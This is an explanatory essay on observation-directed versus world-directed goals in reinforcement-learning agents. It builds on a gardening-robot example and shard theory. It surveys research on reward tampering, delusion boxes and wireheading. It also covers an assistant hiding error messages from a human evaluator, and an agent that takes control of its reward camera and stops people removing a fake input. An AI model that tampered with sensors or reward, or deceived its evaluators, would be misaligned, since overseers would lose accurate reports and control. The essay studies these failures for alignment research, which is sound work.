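# Do learned heuristic goals fit the division between goals about observations and goals about the world?

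## What does it mean for a goal to be about observations or about the world?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer system to make a series of decisions. The system acts, its surroundings change, and it receives some information about the result. A scoring procedure assigns a number, called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. Training produces a policy, which is a function that maps what the system has observed so far to its next action. In most current work, a neural network computes this function.

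A policy that scores well often behaves as if it had a goal, and it matters which goal. One common distinction, drawn by Taylor et al. (2016), is between goals about the state of the environment and goals about the system's own sensory data. Arbital's *Environmental goals* gives the example of someone who wants a machine to put a real apricot on a plate and rewards it with a button. The person's goal is about the apricot, but the button produces a signal inside the machine, and a capable machine that seeks the signal has other ways to get it, such as altering the link between the button and the signal.

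### States, observations and histories

To distinguish goals about observations from goals about the world, we need to separate the world from a system's information about it. The standard model that does this is the partially observable Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, which the agent (the system that acts) does not see. The agent receives an observation that depends on the state but may omit things or contain errors. The agent then acts, and the world moves to a new state that depends only on the old state and the action. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it. The agent could see the same view of a door from many places in the maze, and the right move may differ from place to place.

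At step $t$, the state is $s_t$ and the observation is $o_t \sim \Omega(\cdot \mid s_t)$, where "$\sim$" means "drawn at random from". The agent takes action $a_t$, the next state is $s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the scoring procedure gives reward $r_t$. The aim of training is a high expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can give later rewards less weight.

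A single observation does not determine the state, so the best action can depend on the whole history $h_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t)$. The policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ therefore gives the probability of each action given the history. An ideal agent would turn the history into a belief, $P(s_t \mid h_t)$, which assigns a probability to every possible state of the world. This takes too much computation in practice. As *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, trained networks instead summarise the history in a learned vector, a list of numbers.

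A policy acts only on $h_t$ and never receives the state itself. This is true whether it pursues wet soil or a reading on a dial, so we cannot tell which kind of goal a policy has by looking at its inputs.

Whatever computes the reward usually cannot see the state either. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, let the reward depend on the history of observations and actions. For simplicity, they assume that the agent and the reward function receive the same observations, though these can differ. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study a case where the observations differ. An AI assistant is trained on a person's comparisons of samples of its work, but the person sees only part of what happened. In their example, the assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the log.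 If the person interprets a clean log optimistically, training favours hiding the errors.

Their notation distinguishes the two standards. $G(s_1, \ldots, s_T)$ is the true return, the total reward for what actually happens. $G_{\text{obs}}$ is the return that the person expects after seeing the observations, and under their assumptions training selects for the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) points out that a policy with a lower true return can look best only if it makes the evaluator overestimate its return by enough to cover the shortfall.

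All of this concerns what training selects for. What the trained policy pursues is a separate question, because the learning algorithm uses the reward, but the policy need not receive it as an input.

### Two kinds of goal

A utility function $U$ assigns a number to a whole course of events, with higher numbers for better ones. An observation-directed goal has the form

$$U(o_1, \ldots, o_T),$$

and a world-directed goal has the form

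$$U(s_1, \ldots, s_T),$$

where $T$ is the last step. A policy pursues such a goal to the extent that it picks, given $h_t$, the actions that raise the expected value of $U$. "Wants", in what follows, is shorthand for this and implies nothing about feelings.

To see the difference, take two courses of events that produce exactly the same observations from beginning to end while the world behind them differs. An observation-directed utility has to give both the same number. A world-directed utility can give them different numbers. (Strictly speaking, sensors are part of the world, so one can rewrite any function of observations as a function of states. $G_{\text{obs}}$ is such a rewriting: it takes in a sequence of states but depends on them only through what the person sees. "World-directed" is the label for utilities that the sensors' output does not settle.)

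The distinction matters in practice because only an observation-directed goal gives a policy a reason to tamper with a sensor just to change its readings. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. This achieves the car's goal if the goal is a GPS reading, but not if the goal is to be at the destination. However, Everitt and colleagues also show that some reward functions over the full history of observations and actions remove the reason to tamper, provided that some fixed policy reliably does the task.

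Daniel Dewey's "observation-utility maximizer", as *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it, evaluates the expected outcomes of its plans with its actual utility function, and so gains nothing by seizing the device that issues reward. Despite its name, it differs from an agent with an observation-directed goal. *Embedded Agency* also raises a difficulty for the model itself, which is that a real agent is part of its environment and has no well-defined channel through which observations arrive. The observation could be the voltage in a probe, the number in memory, or something the network computes from that number. For many purposes the choice doesn't matter, but it becomes a problem when a policy responds to something computed well downstream of the sensor.

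### The gardening robot

Suppose a robot tends one bed of soil. Each observation $o_t$ consists of a picture from the robot's camera and a moisture percentage from a probe in the bed. The reward is 1 at every step where the probe reads at least 40%, and 0 otherwise. The gardener who set up the robot wants wet soil and uses the probe only to score the robot.

In training, wet soil always looks dark and gives a high reading, and dry soil always looks pale and gives a low one. The bed is always in view, a hose is always within reach, and the robot cannot get at the probe. Such training might produce any of the following three policies.

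W's utility $U_W(s_1, \ldots, s_T)$ is the number of steps at which the soil is wet, and W takes whatever actions it expects to raise that number. It uses the camera and the probe as evidence about whether the soil is wet.

O wants a high reading. Its utility $U_O(o_1, \ldots, o_T)$ is the number of steps at which the probe reads at least 40%.

H sprays whenever the soil in view looks pale and a hose is in reach, and it stops when the soil looks dark. This rule for action is the entire description of H, and it includes no quantity that H tries to raise.

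Suppose a training episode lasts ten steps and begins with a dry bed. Three bursts of water bring the soil to 40%, and it stays wet until the episode ends. At each of the first three steps, W sprays because it has no other way to wet the soil, O because it has no other way to raise the reading, and H because the soil looks pale and the hose is there. From step 4, the soil is wet and dark and the reading is high. H stops spraying, and we can assume that W and O do too, since more water would add nothing to either's utility. Each collects reward at steps 4 to 10, for a total of 7.

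The tie does not depend on these numbers. In every sequence of events in training, the soil is wet exactly when the reading is high, so $U_W$ and $U_O$ both equal the total reward. The soil also looks pale exactly when more water would help, so H's rule picks the same action as W and O, though each chooses it differently. The learning algorithm compares policies by reward, which here gives it no basis for selecting one over the others.

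Something else must then determine which policy emerges. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general situation, in which two settings of a network's parameters do equally well on the training data but behave differently on other inputs. Which one training finds depends on inductive biases (the kinds of function that a network and its learning algorithm tend towards) and on accidents such as the random starting values. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes a similar point about far more capable systems. Some people expect such systems to pursue reward, others expect a bundle of context-dependent patterns, and others expect an almost arbitrary long-term goal. The same argument supports each prediction, because a system of any of these kinds would behave in ways that training rewards.

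### Proxies, misgeneralisation and intermediate features

A proxy is something that was correlated with the intended goal in training but may not be elsewhere. For the gardener, a high reading and a dark look are both proxies for wet soil. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect networks to learn proxies because they are often easier to learn than the real objective. Proxies may rest on simpler features or give feedback more often. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but produced people who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

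Goal misgeneralisation is the competent pursuit of an unintended goal outside the training distribution, the range of situations met in training. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert that did so. When the researchers swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still steered past obstacles and followed it, even as its reward became more and more negative. This was goal misgeneralisation because the agent kept its skill but pursued the wrong goal. When they instead flipped the agent's observations upside down, it got stuck in one spot, which was a loss of skill. The agent could observe its past reward, so its persistence in following the wrong partner is also evidence against the idea that it was pursuing the reported reward.

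In the gardening robot example, the intended goal is what the gardener wants, so W counts as the success and O and H as possible failures. Langosco and colleagues instead call the training reward the intended objective. By that standard, W would misgeneralise if the probe broke and always read zero, because it would go on competently watering the bed for no reward. The gardener would see nothing wrong with that.

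The last term, "intermediate feature", means any quantity that the network computes between raw input and action, such as "pale soil in view" or, for an agent in a maze, "yellow object to the upper right". Murphy describes an encoder, a part of the agent that turns a large observation such as an image into a short list of numbers, which helps the agent focus on what is relevant. H responds to two intermediate features, pale soil and a hose in reach. Pale soil is not a raw observation, since many different pictures count as showing it, and it is not a fact about moisture, since soil can look pale and be wet.

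This is why H is hard to place in the two-way division. Its goal can be read as wet soil, with colour as crude evidence for it, or as a dark picture, much as O's goal is a high number. H may also rank no outcomes at all, and "goal" may be the wrong word for a rule that ties a feature to an action.

Part of the disagreement is about what "goal" means. Shah and colleagues count a goal as consistent with a policy's behaviour when one can view that behaviour as doing the task well, whether or not the network represents the goal internally. By that test, H's behaviour in training is equally consistent with wanting wet soil and wanting a high reading. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) contrasts behavioural approaches like this with mechanistic ones, which take a goal to be a distinct state of the model that researchers could measure, and it concludes that no objective measurement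 of goal-directedness is possible. That conclusion may be too strong, but even if it holds, W, O and H would not act alike everywhere (H and W would differ on a bed of soil dyed black, for example), and they plainly differ in how they arrive at an action. Do those differences make H a third kind of thing, or is it one of the first two, badly described?

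## Why might a capable agent have to want one or the other?

Suppose someone locks the robot's hose behind a gate. H stops watering, because its rule applies only when a hose is in reach. W and O would look for a way through the gate, since each can work out that opening it leads to water and that water leads to what it wants. Working back from an outcome to the steps that produce it is a large part of what people mean by capability. This ability is also the strongest support for the two-way division, because an agent that chooses between futures needs some standard for comparing them.

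### The planner argument

Call an agent a planner if it chooses actions by predicting where they lead. The argument then has four steps:

1. A planner considers several plans and predicts the future that would follow from each.
2. To choose among these futures, it needs a function that scores them.
3. The function can only take as its argument something that the planner predicts.
4. A planner predicts what its sensors will report and what state the world will be in. Its score therefore depends on predicted observations alone, or it depends on the predicted world.

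In symbols, the planner picks the plan $\pi$ with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,U(x_1, \ldots, x_T) \mid h_t, \pi\,\right],$$

where each $x$ is either an observation or a state.

Suppose the robot can now reach the moisture probe. It can press a wet sponge against the probe at step 1, which gives a high reading at steps 2 to 10 but leaves the bed dry. Watering gives wet soil and a high reading at steps 4 to 10. W and O make the same predictions about both plans, and both score watering at 7. But O scores the sponge at 9 and W scores it at 0, so O uses the sponge and W waters the bed.

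The fourth step holds even for a planner that cares about both its observations and the world, because any score for whole courses of events either depends only on the observations or doesn't. A robot that wants the soil wet and the reading high can give different scores to two futures with identical observations, which makes its goal world-directed by the definition above. The drawback is that "world-directed" then covers every goal that isn't purely about observations, including goals about the robot's own movements. If the argument fails for trained policies, it fails earlier, where it assumes a planner with a score.

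### Designs that score the input and designs that score the world

The argument grew out of work on idealised agents whose designers write the utility function down. Daniel Dewey argued in 2011 that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is expected reward, and that this goal does not match what people want. He proposed agents that start with a pool of possible utility functions and learn which to trust. Such an agent scores a history $h$ by

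$$\sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h),$$

so that each candidate counts in proportion to its probability. Reward can then serve as evidence about the goal without being the goal. This was a proposal for a class of agents, and it leaves the designer to specify what counts as evidence for one utility function over another.

In the same year, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, by Ring and Orseau, gave a sharper account of what goes wrong with goals about input. It compares four agents with unlimited computing power, each given a "delusion box" that lets it rewrite its observations before they reach it. One agent maximises reward, one seeks a goal that it recognises from its observations, one tries to predict its next observation, and one seeks knowledge.

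For the reward maximiser, the calculation is short. Let $p$ be the agent's probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least $p$, because a working box can supply the maximum at every step. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

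If honest work brings an average reward of 0.7, the threshold is about 0.77. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become that sure. The goal-seeker uses the box when faking the right observations takes fewer steps than earning them. The predictor uses it to feed itself a sequence it can easily predict.

The knowledge-seeker is the exception because it wants observations that rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, and a box that shows the agent only what the agent has programmed can't provide many of those. Yet its utility depends only on what it has done and observed. A goal about input therefore doesn't always favour faking the input, but it does when the agent can specify in advance which inputs it wants. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" because not all the arguments are full proofs.

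Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, offered a way out. His agent first learns a model of its environment and then computes utility from the model. If $q$ is the learned model and $z$ is a possible history of the model's internal states, the utility of a history is

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\,u_q(h, z).$$

If a robot built this way wanted wet soil, its utility at each step would be the probability that the soil is wet, given everything the robot has seen and done. If the robot has pressed a sponge against the probe, a high reading is poor evidence of wet soil, so the sponge plan scores badly.

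Hibbard worked through two small examples. In the first, three on/off variables run through a fixed cycle, with a 1% chance at each step that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent sees two of the variables, can overwrite what it sees, and scores 1 whenever its guess matches the third. Its expected score is the probability that its guess is right, and without real observations it slowly loses track of the cycle, so Hibbard proved that it doesn't overwrite them. In the second example, the agent bets on a variable that it sees directly. It scores 0.875 on average if it watches the variable and 0.5 if it keeps faking its input.

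As Hibbard says, these are two cases, and there is no general theorem. The incentive to keep looking also disappears in a fully predictable world, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs its sensors. The designer must also describe wet soil before the agent has learned anything, and the description must match something in the model the agent later learns. If nothing matches, the agent may fail. Even if something matches, the agent still depends on its model being accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

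Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a utility based on a learned model is still a function of the entire history, because the agent infers the model from the history. His construction also shows that the division inside a planner lies in how the score is calculated, since only W's calculation uses an estimate of the soil.

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, make this conversion explicit. They give the human a utility over states and the agent a utility over histories. To compare the two, they convert the human's utility into the form

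$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,U(s_1, \ldots, s_T) \mid h_T\,\right],$$

which is the utility that the human should expect given what the agent has seen and done. Misalignment is then the average gap between this quantity and the agent's utility, over the histories that the agent's behaviour actually produces. In the original training set-up, O's misalignment is zero by this measure, because wet soil and a high reading never come apart. It becomes positive once O can reach the probe and uses the sponge.

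Corrupted reward fits the same scheme. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) splits a state into an inner part and a "self-delusion", a function that alters the reward signal on its way to the agent. An agent whose utility depends only on the inner part has no incentive to apply a delusion, whereas an agent whose utility equals the reward it receives gets the most utility from a delusion that fixes the reward at 1. An agent that learns its utility function from evidence, as in Dewey's proposal, might also do something similar indirectly, by shifting the evidence towards a function that is easier to satisfy.

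Some of these problems have separate remedies. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, describe an agent that scores every future with its current reward function, even futures in which that function has changed. A robot built this way would gain nothing by lowering the probe's threshold from 40% to 10%, because it would still judge the result by the 40% standard. This remedy doesn't address the sponge, which corrupts the input to the reward function but leaves the function unchanged.

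### The box and the camera

All of these agents begin with a utility function, or a rule for learning one, that somebody chose. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne asked in 2022 what happens when an agent must learn from experience what its reward depends on. Cohen, Hutter and Badri Vellambi had already argued, in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), that reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to gain power over the source of its reward. The 2022 argument explains how an agent might come to have that aim even if its designers measured the right thing.

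In a thought experiment, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately shows how well the world is going. A camera points at the display, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent could hypothesize that its reward equals the number on the box, or that it equals the number in the camera's image. The two numbers have always matched, so both hypotheses fit all the past data equally well.

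This resembles the tie between W and O, except that here a single agent holds both hypotheses and can test them by writing "1" on a sheet of paper and holding it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. The agent will receive 0.6 if reward depends on the box and 1 if it depends on the camera.

A long future can make the test worthwhile even for an agent that strongly doubts it will find anything. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, the agent expects another 1,000 steps, and it gives the camera hypothesis a probability of only 1%. If that hypothesis is true, the paper adds 0.4 to each later step. The expected gain is therefore about 4, while a test that wastes one step loses at most 0.6.

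The reward comes from the camera's image, so the test returns 1 and rules out the box hypothesis. The agent then has a reason to keep a "1" in front of the camera and to stop anyone from removing it. It could also run the same test further along the chain, on the cable or the computer's memory. Such experiments push an agent towards whatever its reward physically depends on.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne assume four conditions to reach this point. The agent must form hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does. It must plan rationally under uncertainty and understand the drawbacks and benefits of learning. It must not start with a strong bias towards the box hypothesis. And the experiment must require little sacrifice whichever hypothesis is true. To extend the argument to catastrophe, they also assume that an agent with enough possible actions can intervene in its reward,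 and that an advanced agent can beat weaker opponents where winning is possible. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the conclusion that such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy.

A designer would most like the condition about bias to fail, because an agent that began almost certain of the box hypothesis might never find the test worth running. But adding ordinary data can't produce that bias, since the box and the camera agree in such data.

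### Can training aim past the sensors?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, argued more broadly in 2022 that nobody knows how to use reward and sensory input to make a system care about particular things in its environment, rather than fairly shallow functions of its sense data and reward. He accepted that a goal could come to refer to the environment by accident, as some human goals do, but objected that the methods are designed to target only the input.

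He added that for any function of a webcam's picture, some worlds that produce the right picture are unsafe for the people outside the frame. An agent powerful enough to arrange the picture could do so in ways that kill everyone. This is again the difference between a goal about observations, $U(o_1, \ldots, o_T)$, and a goal about the world, $U(s_1, \ldots, s_T)$, but with much higher stakes.

The alignment researcher Alex Turner replied that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the role of reward. Reward changes how a network computes its actions, but the network need not come to represent or pursue reward. On this view, training can produce goals about real objects if it strengthens computations that concern those objects, even though reward is a crude signal. Turner added that nobody knows how to make a trained system care about its sensory input, either.

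Turner is right that the claim about methods is symmetrical. The tie between W and O is an example. But Yudkowsky's point about the webcam still holds, because it is about which goals would be safe if a powerful agent had them. It doesn't imply that training will produce an agent that cares about the picture.

### Premises that a trained policy may not meet

Turner's reply also applies to the box and the camera. The experiment tells an agent what its reward depends on, but this changes what the agent pursues only if it treats reward as its guide to success. W could run the same test with the sponge, learn that reward follows the probe, and keep watering the bed. A policy that never receives its reward as an input couldn't observe the result.

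Cohen has answered that the argument makes no claim about an agent's ultimate motives. An agent that refines its idea of success according to the reward it observes, and then pursues success, will behave as the argument predicts, whatever its deeper reasons. This is a good answer for agents of that kind, and the remaining dispute is whether training produces them. W is not one of them, because its idea of success is already fixed and no amount of reward for a wet sponge would revise it.

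The requirement that an agent explicitly score futures excludes more policies. Everitt and Hutter distinguish agents that plan with a model of the environment from "model-free" agents, which learn only an estimate of the reward to expect from each action in the present situation. A model-free agent can take the action with the highest estimate without predicting any future. Its scores attach to actions, so it is unclear whether they take predicted observations or predicted states as their argument. H does not score even actions.

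An agent's values may also lie outside the scores it assigns. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that part of what humans and other animals value lies in how they divide up the possibilities. If so, two robots with the same scoring function could behave differently because only one ever considers the sponge.

One defence is that any policy can be described as maximising some utility, but this can't show that H wants wet soil or a high reading. Dewey described how to construct such a utility function: it assigns 1 to a history in which every action is the one the policy would have taken, and 0 to any other. H maximises the resulting function perfectly, but only because the function restates H's rule. We therefore learn nothing from it about a locked gate or a reachable probe that we couldn't already learn from the rule.

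A better defence appeals to capability. Everitt and Hutter suggest that any intelligent agent has an incentive to come closer to ideal reasoning, so agents may converge on it as they grow more intelligent. They add that a model-free agent may be modelling its environment implicitly, though they warn against reading too much into results about ideal agents when the agent is a practical one. An agent that already cares how things turn out does have this incentive, because better planning gets it more of what it wants, but H has no outcome that better planning would help it reach. Only further training, on tasks that its rule handles badly, could turn H into a planner, and whether training does this is an empirical question.

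The remaining assumption is that one score governs every situation. A robot might plan for wet soil in the garden but for a high reading at its charging dock, where it can see only the dial. One score depends on the soil and the other on the reading, so the division can classify each score, but it gives no single answer for the robot. Shard theory rejects the assumption, because it holds that a trained system's values are a collection of influences that different situations activate.

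Defenders can reply that such a robot works against itself. At the dock it might use battery power to fix a sponge to the probe, and in the garden it might use more to take the sponge off, which leaves it worse off by both standards than a robot with one consistent goal. A capable agent would have reason to settle the conflict. However, the waste occurs only because what the robot does at the dock affects what happens in the garden. If the robot can't reach the probe from the dock, the two goals don't conflict, and it can keep both without this waste.

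## What is a contextual heuristic, and why does it seem to fit neither kind?

The robot that wants wet soil when it is in the garden and a high reading when it is at its dock plans in both places. It compares possible futures each time, and only the standard it uses changes. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 that learned values begin as something much simpler. Their shard theory describes how human values form, and they expect much of it to apply to artificial networks trained by reinforcement learning. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active only in some situations. The simplest kind is a contextual heuristic, which pushes towards certain actions when the brain or network detects certain features.

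### How a taste of juice becomes a habit

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who comes to like juice. They assume that most of the baby's brain circuits start out roughly random, that the brain learns to predict its own sensory input, and that it also learns by reinforcement. Genes supply some crude reward circuits, one of which responds to sugar. The habit then develops in stages:

1. The baby waves its arms about, and by luck some juice reaches its tongue. The sugar triggers reward.
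2. Reward triggers credit assignment, in which the brain strengthens the computations that seem to have led to the reward. These include the ones that detected a juice pouch in front of the baby and the ones that moved its arm.
3. The next time the baby sees a pouch in front of it, the same computations are more likely to run, so it is more likely to reach out. If it gets juice again, they grow stronger.
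4. The habit spreads to nearby situations. A baby that glimpses a pouch to one side may turn towards it, which puts the pouch where the baby already knows how to grab it. Juice follows, and the tendency to turn grows stronger too.

At this stage the baby has a few responses, each triggered by something its brain has detected, rather than a general desire for juice. None of them is active in an empty room. The same process could produce social values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile brings reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke. The person is then more inclined to spend time with the friend when the friend is nearby.

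David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview of the theory, describes the simplest shard as a circuit that responds to a particular feature with a fixed sequence of behaviour. Udell doesn't think such a circuit is much like a planner. He also suggests that the brain's credit assignment might be as crude as strengthening everything that ran in the last 30 seconds, except what was already running before that. This would strengthen random twitches along with useful computations, but the twitches wouldn't keep growing stronger because they don't reliably lead to reward.

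Udell concludes that a simple agent will pick up many proxies at once. Any feature that the network can detect and that helps even a little to bring reward in training can gain some influence. The gardening robot might therefore learn to spray when it sees pale soil and, separately, when it gets a low reading.

### Does reward become the goal?

Shard theory depends on Turner's claim that training a network with reward need not make it pursue reward. In a separate 2022 essay, he defined a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward.

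His example is a robot that puts trash in a bin while a person presses a reward button each time it succeeds. When the person presses the button, the robot's network has been processing trash and bins, so the reward strengthens those computations. Suppose the robot later learns what the button does and considers pressing it. Doing so would make it more inclined to press the button again, but nothing it has learned so far would lead it to seek that result. If it plans for trash to end up in the bin, it even has a reason to leave the button alone, because a robot that cared about the button would put away less trash.

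Turner argued that training can select for high reward without producing agents that seek it, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Like Langosco and colleagues, he pointed to human evolution as a precedent.

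This defeats the objection, but it doesn't show that reward optimizers are unlikely. To show that, Turner also needs the premise that few of an agent's early computations are about reward, so reinforcement has few such computations to strengthen. When someone asked why an early agent wouldn't think "putting trash away will bring reward", he answered that one might as well ask why an agent in a blue room wouldn't think "putting trash away will make the wall blue". Turner later acknowledged that this comparison is less convincing for a language model that has read about reward before reinforcement begins.

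Another argument for reward as the goal comes from convergence theorems, which give conditions under which a learning algorithm finds the policy with the most reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, repeatedly passes the value of a rewarding state back to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world brought enormous reward, the algorithm would eventually produce a policy of travelling there to take it. But an agent that learns from experience is guaranteed to find the highest-reward policy only if it keeps trying every action in every state. Turner pointed out that a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself, so we can't use the theorems to predict what real agents will pursue.

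Turner said his argument is mainly about methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment. If engineers build an agent to search for plans with high predicted reward, it will pursue reward. Turner also accepted that some people care about reward for its own sake. He guessed that most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. So reward can become part of what an agent values, though he expected it to be a secondary part.

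### A formula for heuristics

The following formula is an illustration, not something Pope and Turner proposed, but it makes the contrast with a utility function easier to see:

$$P(a \mid h_t) \;\propto\; \exp\left(\sum_i g_i(z_t)\, b_i(a, z_t)\right)$$

Here $z_t$ is the set of intermediate features the network computes from the history $h_t$. The number $g_i(z_t)$, between 0 and 1, measures how active heuristic $i$ is, and $b_i(a, z_t)$ measures how strongly it favours action $a$. The sign "$\propto$" means that we divide by the total over all actions, so the probabilities add up to 1.

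In robot H, one heuristic is active when the soil looks pale and a hose is in reach, and it adds 5 to the logit for spraying. Another is active when the soil looks dark, and it adds 5 to the logit for waiting. When the first heuristic is active, the probability of spraying is $e^5/(e^5 + 1)$, or about 99.3%. H as described earlier always sprays in this situation, and a number larger than 5 would bring the probability as close to 100% as we like.

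Heuristics can also compete. Suppose we give H a third one, which adds 4 to returning to the dock when the battery is low. If the battery runs low while the soil is pale and a hose is in reach, H sprays with a probability of about 73% and goes to the dock with a probability of about 27%. (The formula assumes that all heuristics use one shared set of features. *Shard Theory* also allows for shards with feature detectors of their own.)

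W and O must predict what will happen if they spray and if they wait before they can use $U_W(s_1, \ldots, s_T)$ or $U_O(o_1, \ldots, o_T)$ to choose an action. H needs only the present features, because it assigns numbers directly to actions.

If the water supply failed, W and O would stop once they learned that spraying no longer brought water, since it would achieve nothing that either of them wants. H would keep squeezing the trigger for as long as the soil looked pale. Further training could weaken the habit, but H's rule doesn't take into account the knowledge that no water will come.

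The formula alone doesn't rule out planners. We could write W as a single heuristic that is always active, with

$$b(a, z_t) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\,U_W \mid h_t, a\,\right],$$

where the expectation assumes that W acts well after taking $a$, the features $z_t$ include everything W needs for its predictions, and $\beta$ is a large number that makes W pick the best action almost every time. So the sum inside the exponential isn't what sets H apart. What sets it apart is that each $b_i$ is a fixed response that past reward has strengthened, and H doesn't calculate it from a prediction of what the action will bring about.

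### Why an invented utility function does not help

Someone who wants to keep the two-way division might still fall back on Dewey's construction, which works for any policy $\pi$ that always picks a definite action:

$$U_\pi(h_T, a_T) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_t = \pi(h_t) \text{ at every step,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

But W and O each maximise such a function for their own policies too, so all three robots now have the same kind of goal, which is to act as they do. The function also depends on both actions and observations, so if we count the robot's actions as events in the world, it is world-directed by the earlier definition, even for O. The defence fits H into the division only by removing the difference between W and O, which was the reason for the division.

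Suppose a robot distinguishes situations by ten yes-or-no features and has two actions. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible situations and therefore $2^{1{,}024}$ possible rules for choosing an action, a number with 309 digits. The construction fits every one of these rules, so it rules none of them out. Even after we have watched the robot in 1,000 situations, the construction leaves all $2^{24}$ possible rules for the remaining 24 equally open. By contrast, if we know that O wants a high reading and can reach the probe with a wet sponge, we can predict that it will use the sponge before anyone has seen it do so.

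A simple utility function would be useful if it predicted what H does in new situations, but the obvious candidates each predict something H doesn't do. If H wanted wet soil, it would open a locked gate to get at the hose. If it wanted to see dark soil, it would cover the bed with something dark when there was no hose. If it wanted to spray pale soil as often as possible, it would try to stop the soil from turning dark.

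This is partly a matter of degree. Suppose training added heuristics for opening gates, mending leaks and refilling the tank. The description "it wants wet soil" would then predict the robot's behaviour in more situations, although the robot still made no plans. *Shard Theory* takes a similar view of larger collections of shards, describing them as the form a utility function takes in a trained agent with limited resources. A full ranking of possible worlds would be too big for a brain to store, but a brain could store a few terms of it, each active when some concept comes up. That view is plausible for a large, well-coordinated collection, but it doesn't give H a goal, because H has only two rules and neither ranks any outcome.

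### Planners that score their own concepts

Pope and Turner's baby doesn't remain at H's level. As it learns to predict its surroundings, the juice shard begins to influence its choice among plans. The shard favours plans that lead to drinking juice, according to the baby's model of the world. By default the shard does no planning itself but influences a planner that it shares with other shards. We can adapt the formula to this case:

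$$P(p \mid h_t) \;\propto\; \exp\left(\sum_i g_i(z_t)\, v_i(\hat z(p))\right)$$

Here $p$ is a plan, $\hat z(p)$ is the set of features the agent predicts will result from following it, and $v_i$ scores those features. The planner argument now applies, because each active shard scores a predicted future. But each shard is scoring a concept in the agent's model, and it isn't obvious whether such a concept belongs with the observations or with the states of the world.

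Steven Byrnes, who works on AI designs that resemble the brain, described a planner of this kind in 2021. In his design, a value function evaluates the "latent variables" of a learned world model, the quantities that explain the model's input but aren't directly observed. In his example, a person can like football because it is a concept in their model of the world. If they have never conceived of some pattern in their sensory input, they can't like it and so can't plan to bring it about, even if they would find it rewarding once they came across it.

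Byrnes also pointed out that an agent could value two descriptions of the same camera input differently, such as "she is writing funny symbols" and "she is differentiating both sides of the equation". This counts against the view that the agent must be valuing its raw input. An agent could even like or dislike the idea that the universe is infinite, which an ordinary reward function can't assess.

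Reward still trains the value function in this design. The decision theorist Abram Demski reminded Byrnes that the two are not meant to be equal. Reward is what the agent gets now, while a value function should estimate the total still to come. In the standard notation, a correct value function satisfies

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})\,\right].$$

If an agent gets reward for being high up, the top of a slide brings reward but has low value, because the agent will soon be at the bottom. Byrnes accepted the correction. He described reward as something like an outside editor that occasionally changes what the agent values. Between edits, the agent judges plans by its current values, so it has no automatic reason to take control of the reward. It could still come to want this control, as some people come to care mainly about pleasure.

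Such a planner looks world-directed whenever its concepts match things in the world. If the robot scores plans by a latent variable that tracks moisture, it will reject the sponge for the same reason W does. But John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that the match can fail, because what people value is a function of latent variables in their own models of the world, and those variables may not correspond to anything outside the model. He called this the pointers problem.

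A gardener wants to please the spirits that she believes live in her garden. Her goal isn't observation-directed, because she wants more than to see or feel certain things. But if there are no spirits, no true state $s_t$ includes how pleased they are. Under a utility function over true states, she could only succeed in every state or in none, yet she prefers some plans to others. We can preserve the division by letting $s_t$ range over the states that she believes possible. Her goal is then world-directed relative to her own model, which is a weaker claim than that it concerns the real garden.

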